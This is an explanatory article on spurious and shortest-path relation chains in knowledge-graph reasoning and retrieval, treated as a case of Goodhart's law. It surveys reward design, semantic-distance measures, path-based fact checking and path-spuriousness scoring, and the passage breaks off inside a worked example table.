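# Spurious links and shortest-path objectives in knowledge-graph reasoning: a case of Goodhart's law

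## Knowledge graphs, learned reasoning and proxy objectives

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled, directed links between entities, such as people, towns, films or legal statuses. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is a well-known open example. A program can reason over such a graph by following a chain of links from the entities in a question to a possible answer. Many programs learn to do this from examples, and what they learn depends on how training scores a chain. If the score depends only on whether the chain ends at the right answer, or on how short it is, a chain of irrelevant links can score as well as or better than the chain that supports the answer.

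Answering the question "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" requires three links, which Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) list in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*: Gregory had a child, Vrtanes; Vrtanes had a child, Husik; and Husik's canonization status is "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, and Wikidata links him directly to "saint". A program that follows this single link gives the correct answer, but it has looked up Gregory's status instead of his grandchild's.

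The answer alone will not reveal the mistake, but a similar question might. Husik's sons, Pap and Atanagines, did not succeed him as patriarch, reportedly because they were unworthy. If the question were about the canonization status of one of these men, who were Gregory's great-grandsons, the direct link from Gregory would still lead to "saint", as it would for any of his relatives.

Each link in the graph is a triple $(h, r, t)$ of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Gregory the Illuminator, child, Vrtanes). The whole graph is a collection of such triples, $\mathcal{G} \subset \mathcal{E} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{E}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ contains every entity and $\mathcal{R}$ every relation. Some authors call the three parts subject, predicate and object, and many call the graph a "knowledge base". In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020)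 call the definition of a knowledge graph contentious, but their own inclusive definition also has nodes for entities and edges for the relations between them.

A relation path is an ordered sequence of relations, such as child, child, canonization status. The sequence doesn't include the entities in between, so the same path can lead from one starting entity to several others. Gregory had at least two sons, Vrtanes and Aristaces, and Vrtanes had twins, Husik and Grigoris. Following "child" twice from Gregory can therefore lead to more than one person, depending on which of these parent-child links are in the graph.

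Graph distance is the number of links on the shortest path between two entities. The distance between Gregory and "saint" is one, even though the chain that answers the question has three links. Graph distance ignores what the links mean, and researchers often ignore their direction as well. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026), for instance, computes distances on an undirected copy of the graph. This makes sense for many purposes, since a "child" link read backwards is a "parent" link, but it also brings unrelated things close together. Any two people whose status in Wikidata is "saint" are at most two links apart, whatever century or country they lived in.

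### Two tasks on an incomplete graph

A recurring task in this field is predicting missing facts, called knowledge graph completion, which *OMNIA* (2026) defines as recovering triples that are missing from a graph. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, write the task as a query $(e_s, r_q, ?)$, where the goal is to find the entities that truly stand in relation $r_q$ to the source entity $e_s$ but have no such link in the graph. Their example is a graph with the facts that Obama was born in Hawaii and that Hawaii is located in the US, but not the fact that Obama was born in the US. The path through Hawaii supplies the missing fact. A rival approach turns every entity and relation into a vector and computes a plausibility score for any triple directly. It often works well, but it leaves no chain of facts to inspect.

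The other task is question answering, where the input is a sentence and the output is one or more entities. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He et al., 2021) contrasts an easy question with a hard one. "Who was the nominee of The Jeff Probst Show?" needs a single triple. To find the first wife of the TV producer nominated for that show, a system must go from the show to its nominee, check that the nominee is a TV producer, go from the nominee to their spouses, and compare the marriage dates. The search starts from the entities that the question names, such as Gregory or the show, which are called its seed entities.

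The tasks overlap whenever the graph lacks the fact that would settle a question. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who Justin Bieber's brother is. If the graph has a "brother" link from Justin to Jaxon Bieber, the program only has to look it up. Without that link, it can go from Justin to his father Jeremy and from Jeremy to his child Jaxon. This route is weaker evidence than the direct link, since the same two relations would also lead to a sister or back to Justin. Much of what path-based systems learn consists of patterns like this, which support a conclusion most of the time.

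Large knowledge graphs are normally missing many facts. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found a citizenship statement for only 38.26% of the people in Wikidata. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites a Google finding about Freebase, a discontinued graph on which many question sets still rest, that 71% of the people in it had no known place of birth and 75% had no known nationality. Everyone was born somewhere, so at least the first of those figures measures only missing facts. The facts that graphs do contain are much more reliable. The same paper gives an accuracy of 95% for YAGO, another open graph, based on a manual check.

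*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) attributes gaps in knowledge graphs to incomplete sources, inaccessible documents, extraction programs that miss facts in text, and the limited time editors have for a graph like Wikidata, which has more than 100 million items. The gaps are uneven because well-known entities attract more attention. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) notes that Wikidata has a long tail of items with little data.

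The absence of a link is poor evidence that the corresponding fact is false. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph that lists Polish as Marie Curie's only citizenship. A query about whether she was an Australian citizen returns "no" under the closed-world assumption, which treats every absent fact as false, and "unknown" under the open-world assumption, which most web-scale graphs adopt. The graph also lacks her Russian and French citizenships, which she did hold, so a closed-world "no" to either would be wrong.

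Gaps also break long chains more often than short ones. If each link is in the graph with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $k$ links is intact with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.8$, that is 80% for one link and about 51% for three. Real gaps cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but the direction seems right. El Khatib and Difallah (2026) report in *Explore-over-Graph* that question-answering methods that follow existing links become unreliable once missing facts break the path. In Gregory's case, deleting the link between Vrtanes and Husik would break the chain that supports the answer but leave the direct link to "saint" in place.

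### Policies, rewards and retrievers

One way to learn path-finding is by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. A program walks through the graph, and its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next move, given where the program is and what it is looking for. In the version that Lin and colleagues describe, which they take over from an earlier system named MINERVA, the walk starts at the source entity. At every step the program picks one of the links leading out of its current entity, or a special link that loops back to the same entity and so works as a "stay here" move. After a fixed number of steps $T$ the walk ends, and the program receives its reward, a number that training tries to make as large as possible on average:

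$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final entity is a correct answer according to the graph} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to move $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. In words: after a walk that earned a reward, every move on it becomes more likely in similar situations, and after a walk that earned nothing, this update changes nothing. All the moves on a successful walk share the credit equally, including any that had no bearing on the answer.

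Lin and colleagues use a single relation as the query, but a question can take its place. With three steps from Gregory's node, such a program can follow child, child, canonization status, or it can follow canonization status and stay in place for the other two steps. Both walks end at "saint" and earn a reward of 1. The incompleteness of the graph adds an error in the opposite direction, because the reward treats absent facts as false. A program that reaches a true answer gets 0 if the answer's link to the source is missing from the training graph.

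Many recent systems instead divide the work between a retriever and a large language model. The retriever selects facts or paths from the graph, and the language model uses them to write the answer. This is meant to give the model reliable facts, because it sometimes makes facts up when it answers from memory. The retriever has to be selective because the whole graph would never fit into a prompt, and even the neighbourhood of one entity grows exponentially with distance from that entity, as Lan and colleagues note.

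Retrievers select from the graph in different ways. In Think-on-Graph, a language model with no special training explores outward from the seed entities, deciding at each step which links to follow and when to stop. Reasoning on Graphs, or RoG, trains a language model to propose relation paths that might answer the question, then finds where those paths occur in the graph. SubgraphRAG doesn't use paths for selection, but scores all the triples in a large neighbourhood of the seed entities in a single pass and keeps the best ones. GNN-RAG first uses a neural network to choose candidate answers, then retrieves the shortest paths to them, so path length affects what it retrieves even after training.

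In every design, the language model works from what the retriever passes on. Suppose that for the Gregory question it receives only the triple (Gregory the Illuminator, canonization status, saint). The model might detect that the triple is about the wrong person. If it doesn't, it will answer "saint", and a test that checks only answers will mark it correct.

### Why the correct path goes unlabelled

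The obvious remedy would be to show the system the right path for each training example, but usually nobody has recorded it. Lan and colleagues observe that training sets for question answering generally pair questions with answers and don't annotate the reasoning in between. An annotator can often answer a question from general knowledge, but recording the path also requires knowing which relations the graph uses, which way they point, and which entities the path passes through. There may also be several acceptable paths. If the graph has the relevant links for Husik's twin Grigoris, a path through him would work just as well for the question about Gregory's grandchild.

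The problem is worse when predicting missing facts, because the training data are only the graph's own triples. Researchers can hide the fact that Obama was born in the US and reward a program for recovering it, but the hidden triple does not show which other facts imply it. Lin and colleagues therefore train without any "golden" path to imitate, and warn that a program can be rewarded for a path that reaches the answer only by accident.

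Developers therefore train on signals they can compute from the seed entities and the answer alone. One method rewards every answer-reaching path, meaning every path that ends at a correct answer, whether or not it supports that answer. The other treats the shortest paths between the seed entities and the answer as the correct ones. Cattaneo and colleagues list several retrievers trained on shortest paths, including RoG, SubgraphRAG and GNN-RAG. To measure the harm done by this practice, they had to build a dataset, GTSQA, in which every question comes with its ground-truth subgraph, the set of triples it requires.

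In the Gregory question, an endpoint reward gives the one-link path and the three-link path the same score, so chance and ease of discovery decide which one the policy learns. A shortest-path label favours the wrong path, because only the direct link lies on a path of minimal length. That link becomes the only positive example, and all three required triples are labelled irrelevant. A retriever that scores triples individually would learn from this example that links from parent to child do not matter to a question about a grandchild.

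### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people optimise a stand-in for what they want. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted certain monetary measures as targets and the measures had stopped working. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the number people aim at. Writers on machine learning more often call that number the proxy and use "target" for the outcome they wanted, and the rest of this paragraph does the same. A proxy is useful because it tends to rise and fall with the target, but optimisation searches for whatever raises the proxy, including cases where the proxy is high and the target is not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study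 this discrepancy in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the target, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

In knowledge-graph reasoning, the target is a semantically valid path, one whose relations together support the conclusion. The proxy is reaching a correct answer, using few links, or both. A single triple satisfies both the proxy and the target for the question about the nominee of The Jeff Probst Show, but for the question about Gregory's grandchild, the path that does best on the proxy is about Gregory rather than the grandchild.

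## Why short paths are taken as evidence

Preferring short paths is generally reasonable, even though the direct link from Gregory to "saint" is a poor guide to his grandchild's status. Each extra link is another chance for an error. If each link is correct with probability 0.95, as a manual check found for YAGO, and errors are independent, a one-link path contains no false link 95% of the time, a three-link path 86% and a six-link path 74%. Longer chains of inference are also less reliable, because a rule such as "People usually hold the nationality of the country they were born in" has exceptions, and each added step brings its own.

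Short connections are also less likely to be coincidences. FB15k-237, a Freebase extract that many researchers use for tests, has 14,505 entities with about 20 links each on average, according to Lin and colleagues. If every entity had exactly 20 links and their neighbourhoods never overlapped, any starting entity would have 20 entities one link away, 400 two links away and 8,000 three links away. Direct links would reach about one entity in 700, while three-link connections would reach more than half the graph. This is only a rough guide, because real neighbourhoods overlap and some entities have far more links than others.

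Short paths also take less computation to find. Breadth-first search, the standard way to find a path with the fewest links, checks everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Stopping early saves a lot of work and keeps the set of retrieved facts small, which also matters for accuracy. In *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced Model for Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a question-answering program increasingly large portions of Freebase. Larger portions contained the answer more often, but the program's accuracy dropped sharply once the portions exceeded 5,000 entities.

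These are good reasons to prefer the shorter of two relevant paths, but not to prefer an irrelevant link to a relevant chain. A program that only counts links can't distinguish the two cases.

### Fewest links, lowest cost, or any connection

Several different criteria go under the name of a short or successful path. Kivimäki, Shimbo and Saerens (2012), in *Developments in the theory of randomized shortest paths*, define the shortest-path distance between entities $s$ and $t$ as the lowest total cost of any path between them:

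$$d(s,t) = \min_{\pi:\, s \to t} \; \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the positive cost of the link from $i$ to $j$. Setting every cost to 1 gives the number of links, which is the plain graph distance. With unequal costs, a chain of three links can beat a direct one, provided that someone has found a reason to make the direct link more expensive than the other three together.

A program can be rewarded for reaching the answer regardless of path length, but this requires an answer key, so it is only possible in training or testing. Checking whether two entities are connected at all needs no answer key, but it is a very weak test. If the program may follow links in both directions, almost every pair of entities in a large graph passes. In the Gregory question, this test doesn't single out "saint", because Gregory's node is probably also connected to "blessed", the status below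 it, by an indirect path.

The minimum in the formula also discards information, because the distance depends only on the best path and not on how many paths there are. Kivimäki and colleagues call this a major drawback. Two people who once had the same employer are two links apart, and so are two people who shared an employer, a school and three film credits. One alternative is to measure how long a random walker takes to get from one entity to the other and back, which reflects the number of paths. In some kinds of very large graph, however, that measure depends almost entirely on how many links each entity has.

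### Relatedness in semantic networks

The idea that distance in a graph can stand for distance in meaning is much older than today's knowledge graphs. Rada, Mili and colleagues (1989), in *Development and application of a metric on semantic nets*, applied it to semantic networks, whose nodes are concepts. They defined the distance between two sets of concepts $A$ and $B$ as the average shortest-path length over all pairs:

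$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} d(a,b).$$

The results correlated significantly with people's judgements of distance. But the network had hierarchical relations, and Rada and colleagues warned that the measure needs amending for other relations, such as "cause".

Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, describe the network that Rada's group used, a hierarchy of 15,000 medical terms for indexing articles, in which every link means "broader than". They call the results in document retrieval surprisingly good for such a simple measure, and credit the uniform type of link and the narrow subject. In a hierarchy, a long path implies that two things have only a very general category in common. The path from "nickel" to "dime" goes up only to "coin" and back down, while the path from "nickel" to "credit card"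 climbs to the more abstract "medium of exchange". A link from a saint to his canonization status doesn't run between specific and general categories, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Even within a hierarchy, links do not all cover the same conceptual distance. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, gave examples from WordNet, a large network of English words. One link leads from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", which is a small step, and one link leads from "phytoplankton" to "living thing", which is a huge one. He proposed to score two concepts by how informative their shared category is:

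$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \max_{c \in S(c_1, c_2)} \left[-\log p(c)\right],$$

where $S(c_1,c_2)$ is the set of categories that contain both concepts and $p(c)$ is the probability of meeting an instance of $c$ in ordinary text. A category that contains everything has probability 1 and contributes nothing, however few links lead to it.

Resnik compared link counting and information content with human similarity ratings for 28 pairs of nouns. Link counting had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings and information content 0.79, against about 0.90 for people who repeated the rating task. His longer article, *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1999), gives the individual ratings. Link counting treats "monk" and "slave", for example, as more similar than "furnace" and "stove", because the first pair is three links apart and the second is seven. People rated the first pair's similarity at 0.55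 out of 4 and the second's at 3.11. Information content also ranks these two pairs in the wrong order.

The case against path length is weaker than the two correlations suggest. Resnik also tested a measure by Leacock and Chodorow that takes the logarithm of the path length. It beat information content on the same nouns but lost on a larger set. Taking a logarithm keeps the pairs in essentially the same order, so part of link counting's weaker result must come from how its scores are spaced. A more serious problem affected both approaches. "Tobacco" came out as more similar to "horse" than to "alcohol", because "horse" is slang for heroin and both words therefore fall under "narcotic". The link is correct, but it applies to an unintended sense of "horse".

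Researchers also tried to correct the distances by weighting the links. Jiang and Conrath, in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (1997), considered how crowded the network is around a link, how deep the link lies, its type and its strength. Budanitsky and Hirst later compared five measures for catching misspellings that form real words, and Jiang and Conrath's did best.

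### Fact checking by path

A general knowledge graph mixes thousands of kinds of links, and some of its entities are hubs, with so many links that almost anything can be joined through them. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, designed a path cost with hubs in mind. They built a graph of 3 million entities and about 23 million links from the fact boxes of Wikipedia articles, and discarded the names and directions of the relations. To check a claim, their program looks for the best path between its subject and its object, where a path $v_1 v_2 \dots v_n$ has the score

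$$\frac{1}{1 + \log k(v_2) + \log k(v_3) + \dots + \log k(v_{n-1})}$$

and $k(v)$ is the number of links that entity $v$ has. The sum covers only the entities in between, so a direct link always scores 1, the maximum.

Suppose someone claims that a certain actor was married to a certain director. In this invented example, both are linked to "United States", which has 100,000 links. The path through it has one intermediate entity and scores $1/(1 + \ln 100{,}000) \approx 0.08$. A longer path runs from the actor to a short film with 5 links, then to a small production company with 8 links, and then to the director. This three-link path scores higher than the two-link one, at $1/(1 + \ln 5 + \ln 8) \approx 0.21$. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, any two paths can be compared by multiplying the link counts of their intermediate entities, which gives 100,000 for the first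 path and 40 for the second. The path with the smaller product scores higher.

The product can also be read as the probability that a walker follows the path, if the walker leaves each intermediate entity by a randomly chosen link. This probability is $1/5 \times 1/8$, or 1 in 40, for the film route and 1 in 100,000 for the route through "United States". A random walk would therefore hardly ever take a low-scoring path. For the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, the best path the program found ran through generic entities such as Canada, and the claim received a low score.

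But the film route is evidence that the actor and the director worked together, not that they married. Because the method drops the relation names, it gives "was married to", "was sued by" and "never met" the same score for the same two people. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only the simplest predicates, such as "is a", and can't handle negation. The discount for hubs doesn't help with Gregory either. "Saint" is surely a hub, but its links don't count because it is the end of the path. The direct link therefore scores the maximum of 1, and the chain through Vrtanes and Husik must score less.

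The tests were on a large scale. In each of four subject areas, the researchers combined every subject with every object, so that "Rome is the capital of Italy" competed with "Rome is the capital of India", and removed the links that stated the true claims. They then estimated how often a true claim would outscore a false one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Claims about | True claim scores higher |
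|---|---|
| Directors of Oscar-winning films | 95% |
| Spouses of US presidents | 98% |
| Capitals of US states | 61% |
| Capitals of countries | 95% |

Three of these results are impressive, but each test involved a single relation. The program had to match cities with countries, but not determine whether a city was the capital or merely the largest port. For claims about people's degrees and workplaces, the scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for workplaces). The graph held little information about many of these people, which made the task harder.

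A follow-up, *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017), restores some of the missing information. It uses how often two relations occur together in the graph to estimate how similar they are. One of its two methods also combines several short paths instead of relying on the best one, and in many cases the additional paths provided further evidence for a claim.

### Length as a reward

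A fact checker of this kind applies a fixed formula to paths that already exist. Once path length enters a reward, a program also learns to look for short paths. Xiong, Hoang and Wang (2017), in *DeepPath*, trained a program to find paths between pairs of entities that stand in a given relation, such as athletes and their teams, after removing the direct links for that relation. The program knows both ends of the path during the search. A successful path earns a weighted sum of three rewards:

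$$R = \lambda_1 \cdot 1 + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{\text{length}(p)} + \lambda_3 \, r_{\text{diversity}}.$$

The first term rewards reaching the target, the second rewards short paths, and the third rewards paths that differ from those the program has already found. Xiong and colleagues justify the second term by observing that "short paths tend to provide more reliable reasoning evidence", and add that short chains make the search more efficient.

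The inverse of length changes most among short paths. Going from two links to one raises the inverse by 0.5, from three to two by 0.17, and from ten to nine by only 0.01. An inverse-length reward therefore favors brevity most strongly among paths of one to three links, where an irrelevant direct link competes with a short valid chain, and hardly at all among long, rambling paths, where this preference would do the least harm. If the Gregory question were a DeepPath task, the direct link would earn $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ and the correct chain $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2/3$, before any reward for diversity.

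Some of the paths that DeepPath found support the preference for short paths. For predicting a person's nationality, it found a two-link path from the person to their place of birth and then to the country. It also found a three-link path through the person's marriage and the place of the ceremony, which is clearly worse evidence because people can marry abroad. For predicting an athlete's team, however, it found two paths of equal length. One goes from the athlete to their home stadium and then to the team that plays there. The other goes from the athlete to their sport and then to any team that plays it. The length term gives both the same reward. Some later reward designs add a penalty for hubs (entities with many links), which would at least count against a path through "basketball".

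Xiong and colleagues tried to avoid favoring short paths in the first stage of training, when they showed the program example paths. They noted that plain breadth-first search "prefers short paths" and makes useful longer ones hard to learn. They therefore picked a random intermediate entity and searched for one path from the starting entity to it and another from it to the target. They wanted the preference for short paths to come only from the reward, where they could control its weight.

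DeepPath outperformed an older method based on random walks, with a mean average precision (a score for how highly a program ranks the right answers) of 0.572 against 0.541 on one dataset and 0.796 against 0.675 on another. It used about 20 paths per relation, compared with 137 for the older method. These results compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the length term contributed. DeepPath also has a safeguard in the form of a regression, run after the search, that weights each discovered path by how useful it is as a predictor. The regression can reduce the weight of a path that often leads to wrong entities, but it can't recover a good path that the search missed.

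### Shortest paths as training labels

Training a retriever on shortest paths removes the trade-off between accuracy and length, because the shortest path is treated as the right answer. Zhang and colleagues adopted the practice in 2022 for their retriever, SR, on the grounds that the true subgraphs are hard to obtain. They take all the shortest paths from each entity in the question to each answer and split every path into single decisions. A path with relations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ yields $n+1$ training examples: choose $r_1$ given the question, choose $r_2$ given the question and $r_1$, and so on, and finally stop. From the Gregory question, SR would learn to choose "canonization status" first and then stop. Learning to stop there is as harmful as learning to choose the wrong relation, because a retriever that stops after one link never reaches the grandchild.

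The best-known later example is RoG, from Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*. It rests on two approximations. The ideal training signal would be a distribution $Q(z)$ over the relation paths $z$ that are sound plans for answering the question. Luo and colleagues replace it with a uniform distribution over every relation path that connects the question's entity to the answer:

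$$Q(z) \simeq \begin{cases} 1/|\mathcal{Z}| & \text{if some instance of } z \text{ connects them in the graph} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all such paths, which they call valid. They then train only on the shortest members of $\mathcal{Z}$, citing Zhang and colleagues for the choice. The first approximation would leave Gregory's three-link chain in the training data alongside the direct link and many other routes. The second removes it.

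Luo and colleagues recognise that retrieved paths can be noisy or irrelevant, and train the language model to pick out the important ones. But they train it to produce the correct answer from a sample of the same shortest paths, so it gets no example of rejecting the direct link. SR has a similar second stage, in which the program that writes the answer sends the retriever feedback based on the probability of the correct answer given each path. That probability could well be high for the direct link to "saint".

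SubgraphRAG, which *Simple Is Effective* (2024) introduced, scores individual triples. If $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}_q$ is the set of triples on the shortest paths for question $q$, training maximises

$$\sum_{\tau \in \tilde{\mathcal{G}}_q} \log p_\theta(\tau \mid q) \;+\; \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G} \setminus \tilde{\mathcal{G}}_q} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(\tau \mid q)\right),$$

leaving out an additional input that describes each triple's position in the graph. The second sum pushes down the probability of every triple that is not on a shortest path, including all three that the Gregory question needs.

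Developers have known about the risk for some time. *SRTK* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for building such retrievers, distinguishes full supervision, where the correct paths are known, from weak supervision, where only the endpoints are known. It uses shortest paths for weak supervision, but states that the resulting path "may not be the real reasoning chain".

One reason the practice has lasted is that the common test questions suit it. Cattaneo and colleagues report that in WebQSP, one of the two benchmarks that Zhang's and Luo's groups both used, only 34.5% of the test questions need more than one link and none need more than two. When the right path has one link, it is always among the shortest paths, but other paths may be just as short. If someone was born and died in Paris, "place of birth" and "place of death" both reach the answer in one link, and both become positive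 examples for a question about where the person was born.

The labels also work better than the methods they replaced. When Zhang and colleagues replaced other retrieval methods with SR, the share of questions whose top answer was right rose by between 0.4 and 9.7 percentage points. This shows that shortest paths are a useful signal, but those datasets lacked the correct paths, so the result doesn't show how the two compare. Cattaneo and colleagues could make that comparison, and found that shortest paths were often a bad approximation of the correct paths and produced worse retrievers.

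### Distance as surprise

A recent proposal makes path length the definition of plausibility. Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Graph Distance as Surprise*, start from the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience on which living things act and perceive so as to minimise surprise. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of an event's probability under the organism's model of the world. Jhajj and Lin let a knowledge graph play the part of the model, and define the surprise of an entity $e$ in a context $C$, which is a set of entities already under discussion, as

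$$S(e, C) = \min_{c \in C} d(c, e),$$

where $d(c, e)$ is the number of links on the shortest directed path from $c$ to $e$. If no entity in the context has a path to $e$, the surprise is a fixed penalty $\alpha$, which should exceed any distance between connected entities. They add a second term, $\lambda K(\pi)$, which measures how irregular the sequence of relations on the path is by how poorly it compresses.

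Jhajj and Lin give three reasons for using the shortest path. It matches an earlier measure of surprise in the grammar of sentences, which used tree depth. It fits the theory's idea that agents take the course with the lowest cumulative cost. It also suits graph neural networks, in which information travels one link per round of computation and so reaches nearby entities in fewer rounds. These are arguments from consistency and convenience. Jhajj and Lin posit the central assumption, that an entity's negative log-probability is proportional to its distance. This would hold for a random walk along a given path if every entity had the same number of links, since each step would then be equally probable. It fails in a graph with hubs, where Ciampaglia's formula comes closer to the surprise of such a walk because it penalizes passing through a hub more heavily.

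Jhajj and Lin's worked example is the question "Who is the Prime Minister?" in the context "Canada". The graph has "has leader" links from Canada to Justin Trudeau and to Stephen Harper, and both men have a link to the position of prime minister. Joe Biden is also in the graph, but no path leads to him from Canada. With $\alpha = 5$, Trudeau and Harper each have a surprise of 1, the position has 2, and Biden has 5. Jhajj and Lin count the tie as a success because both men have been prime minister of Canada. That is reasonable if the goal is to list the people a phrase might refer to.

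The distance is not enough to answer the question, because "is" asks for one person at one time and the distance contains no dates. The graph also records which of the two men succeeded the other, but those links can't change either distance, since both men are already one link from Canada. The second term doesn't break the tie, because both paths consist of the same single relation. The distance also doesn't depend on what a link means, so if the graph had a "capital" link from Canada to Ottawa, Ottawa would have a surprise of 1 too.

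Jhajj and Lin call the paper work in progress and leave tests on benchmark datasets for later, so there is no evidence yet on how often such ties and mismatches would matter in practice. Their example does show that the measure depends on the graph being complete. Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in March 2025, is not in the example graph. If an editor added him but forgot the link from Canada, he would have a surprise of 5, the same as Biden.

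## What makes a connecting relation spurious

A path is spurious for a question if it ends at a correct answer but its relations, taken together, do not support that answer. They support it if someone who believed the links and understood the relations would have a good reason to accept the answer without already knowing it. The reason doesn't have to be conclusive. Birth in Hawaii proves that someone was born in the US, while birthplace is only good evidence of nationality, but both paths are valid.

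Whether a path is spurious depends on the question. The link from Gregory to "saint" is spurious when the question is about his grandchild, even though it would be valid for a question about Gregory himself. A path to a wrong answer is a different and easier problem, because checking the answer against an answer key will catch it.

### Five kinds of spurious connection

The simplest fault is a false link. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge built partly by volunteers, includes a link from watching a movie to popcorn, marked as a requirement. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019) point out that this link captures a real association even though it is false. A path through it could easily reach a true conclusion, such as that cinemas sell popcorn, so checking conclusions will not reliably expose false links.

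A link can also be true but irrelevant, like the one from Gregory to "saint", or relevant to only part of the question. *Reward on Path* (2026) gives an example of a path that goes straight to a newspaper's language and skips the question's condition about the region where the newspaper circulates. Such a path answers an easier question, which sometimes has the same answer.

In other cases the fault lies in the combination of links. Lin and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for Obama's birthplace. One path goes from Obama to John McCain by "endorsed by", from McCain to the US by "live in", and from the US back along "located in" to Hawaii. The answer is right, but McCain's country of residence has no bearing on where Obama was born, and the last step could just as well have led to Alaska. The first link is also false, since McCain ran against Obama in 2008, but a true link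 such as "ran against" would not improve the path. *VISPATH* (2026), a system for questions that come with an image, chooses links one at a time and then uses a language model to examine each complete chain, because plausible links can form a chain that leads away from the question.

Some links are too vague to prove anything. ConceptNet uses the relation "RelatedTo" to join "tire" to "spare", to "exhaust", to "clothes" and even to "tier", which is merely spelled like it. Chaining such links can connect things that have even less to do with each other. One of the shortest paths from "health" to "computer" runs through "apple", apparently the fruit on one side and the company on the other. Under W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for thesauruses and similar vocabularies, it does not follow that A is related to C if A is related to B and B is related to C. The standard does not allow chaining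 for "close match" either, to keep small mismatches from building up into "compound errors".

Finally, a path may exist only because it runs through a hub. Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026), in *No Data Is Not No Risk*, measured this effect in a graph of 11.4 million companies and other legal entities, joined mostly by ownership. They counted how many entities without a recorded misconduct incident had a connection to at least one entity with such a record:

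| Maximum number of links | Paths through hubs excluded | Paths through hubs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| Two | 21.2% | 22.5% |
| Three | 26.4% | 92.4% |
| Seven or more | 28.5% | 96.2% |

A hub here is an entity with at least 1,000 neighbours, and the graph has only 230 of them. They are enough to put nearly every entity within three links of an entity with a record, so a connection of that length gives very little information about a company. *Comparative visualization of knowledge structures using edge-difference graphs and network flow analysis* (2026), which compares networks of philosophers on Wikipedia, describes the same problem, in which hubs reduce distinct paths to trivial routes through a few general concepts.

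Passing through a hub is a warning sign, but it does not by itself make a path spurious. For example, a program looking for the capital of the country where someone was born has to pass through the country, however many links it has. The five faults can occur together. The Obama path contains a false link, passes through a hub and would prove nothing even without these two faults. According to Lin and colleagues, spurious paths usually outnumber correct ones, and entities with many links often make the problem worse.

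### Swapping the entities

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, describe a spurious path as one that reaches a correct answer "merely by coincidence". A coincidence is unlikely to repeat itself, so they test a path by repeating it with other entities. Their measure, Path Spuriousness, keeps the starting entity and the sequence of relations, and lets every other entity vary. Let $N$ be the number of ways to follow those relations from the starting entity, including the original path, and let $N^{+}$ be the number that end at a correct answer according to the graph. Then

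$$\text{PS} = 1 - \frac{N^{+}}{N}.$$

A score of 0 means the relations always lead to a correct answer, and a score close to 1 means they almost never do. Ideally the score would be a probability over all entities in the world, and the count approximates this using the entities in the graph.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small graph about a man named Tom, who was educated at MIT and at a certain high school. Three paths lead from Tom to MIT:

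| Path from Tom | Places it leads to | Path Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|
| To one of his teachers, then to the teacher's workplace | MIT (through Mary), the high school (through Dave) | $1 - 2/2 = 0$ |
| To a friend, then to the place where the friend was educated | MIT (through John), Stanford (through Alice) | $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ |
| To his country of birth, then to someone else born there, then to a university that this person visited | MIT and CMU (through Jerry), UC Berkeley (through Bob) | $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ |

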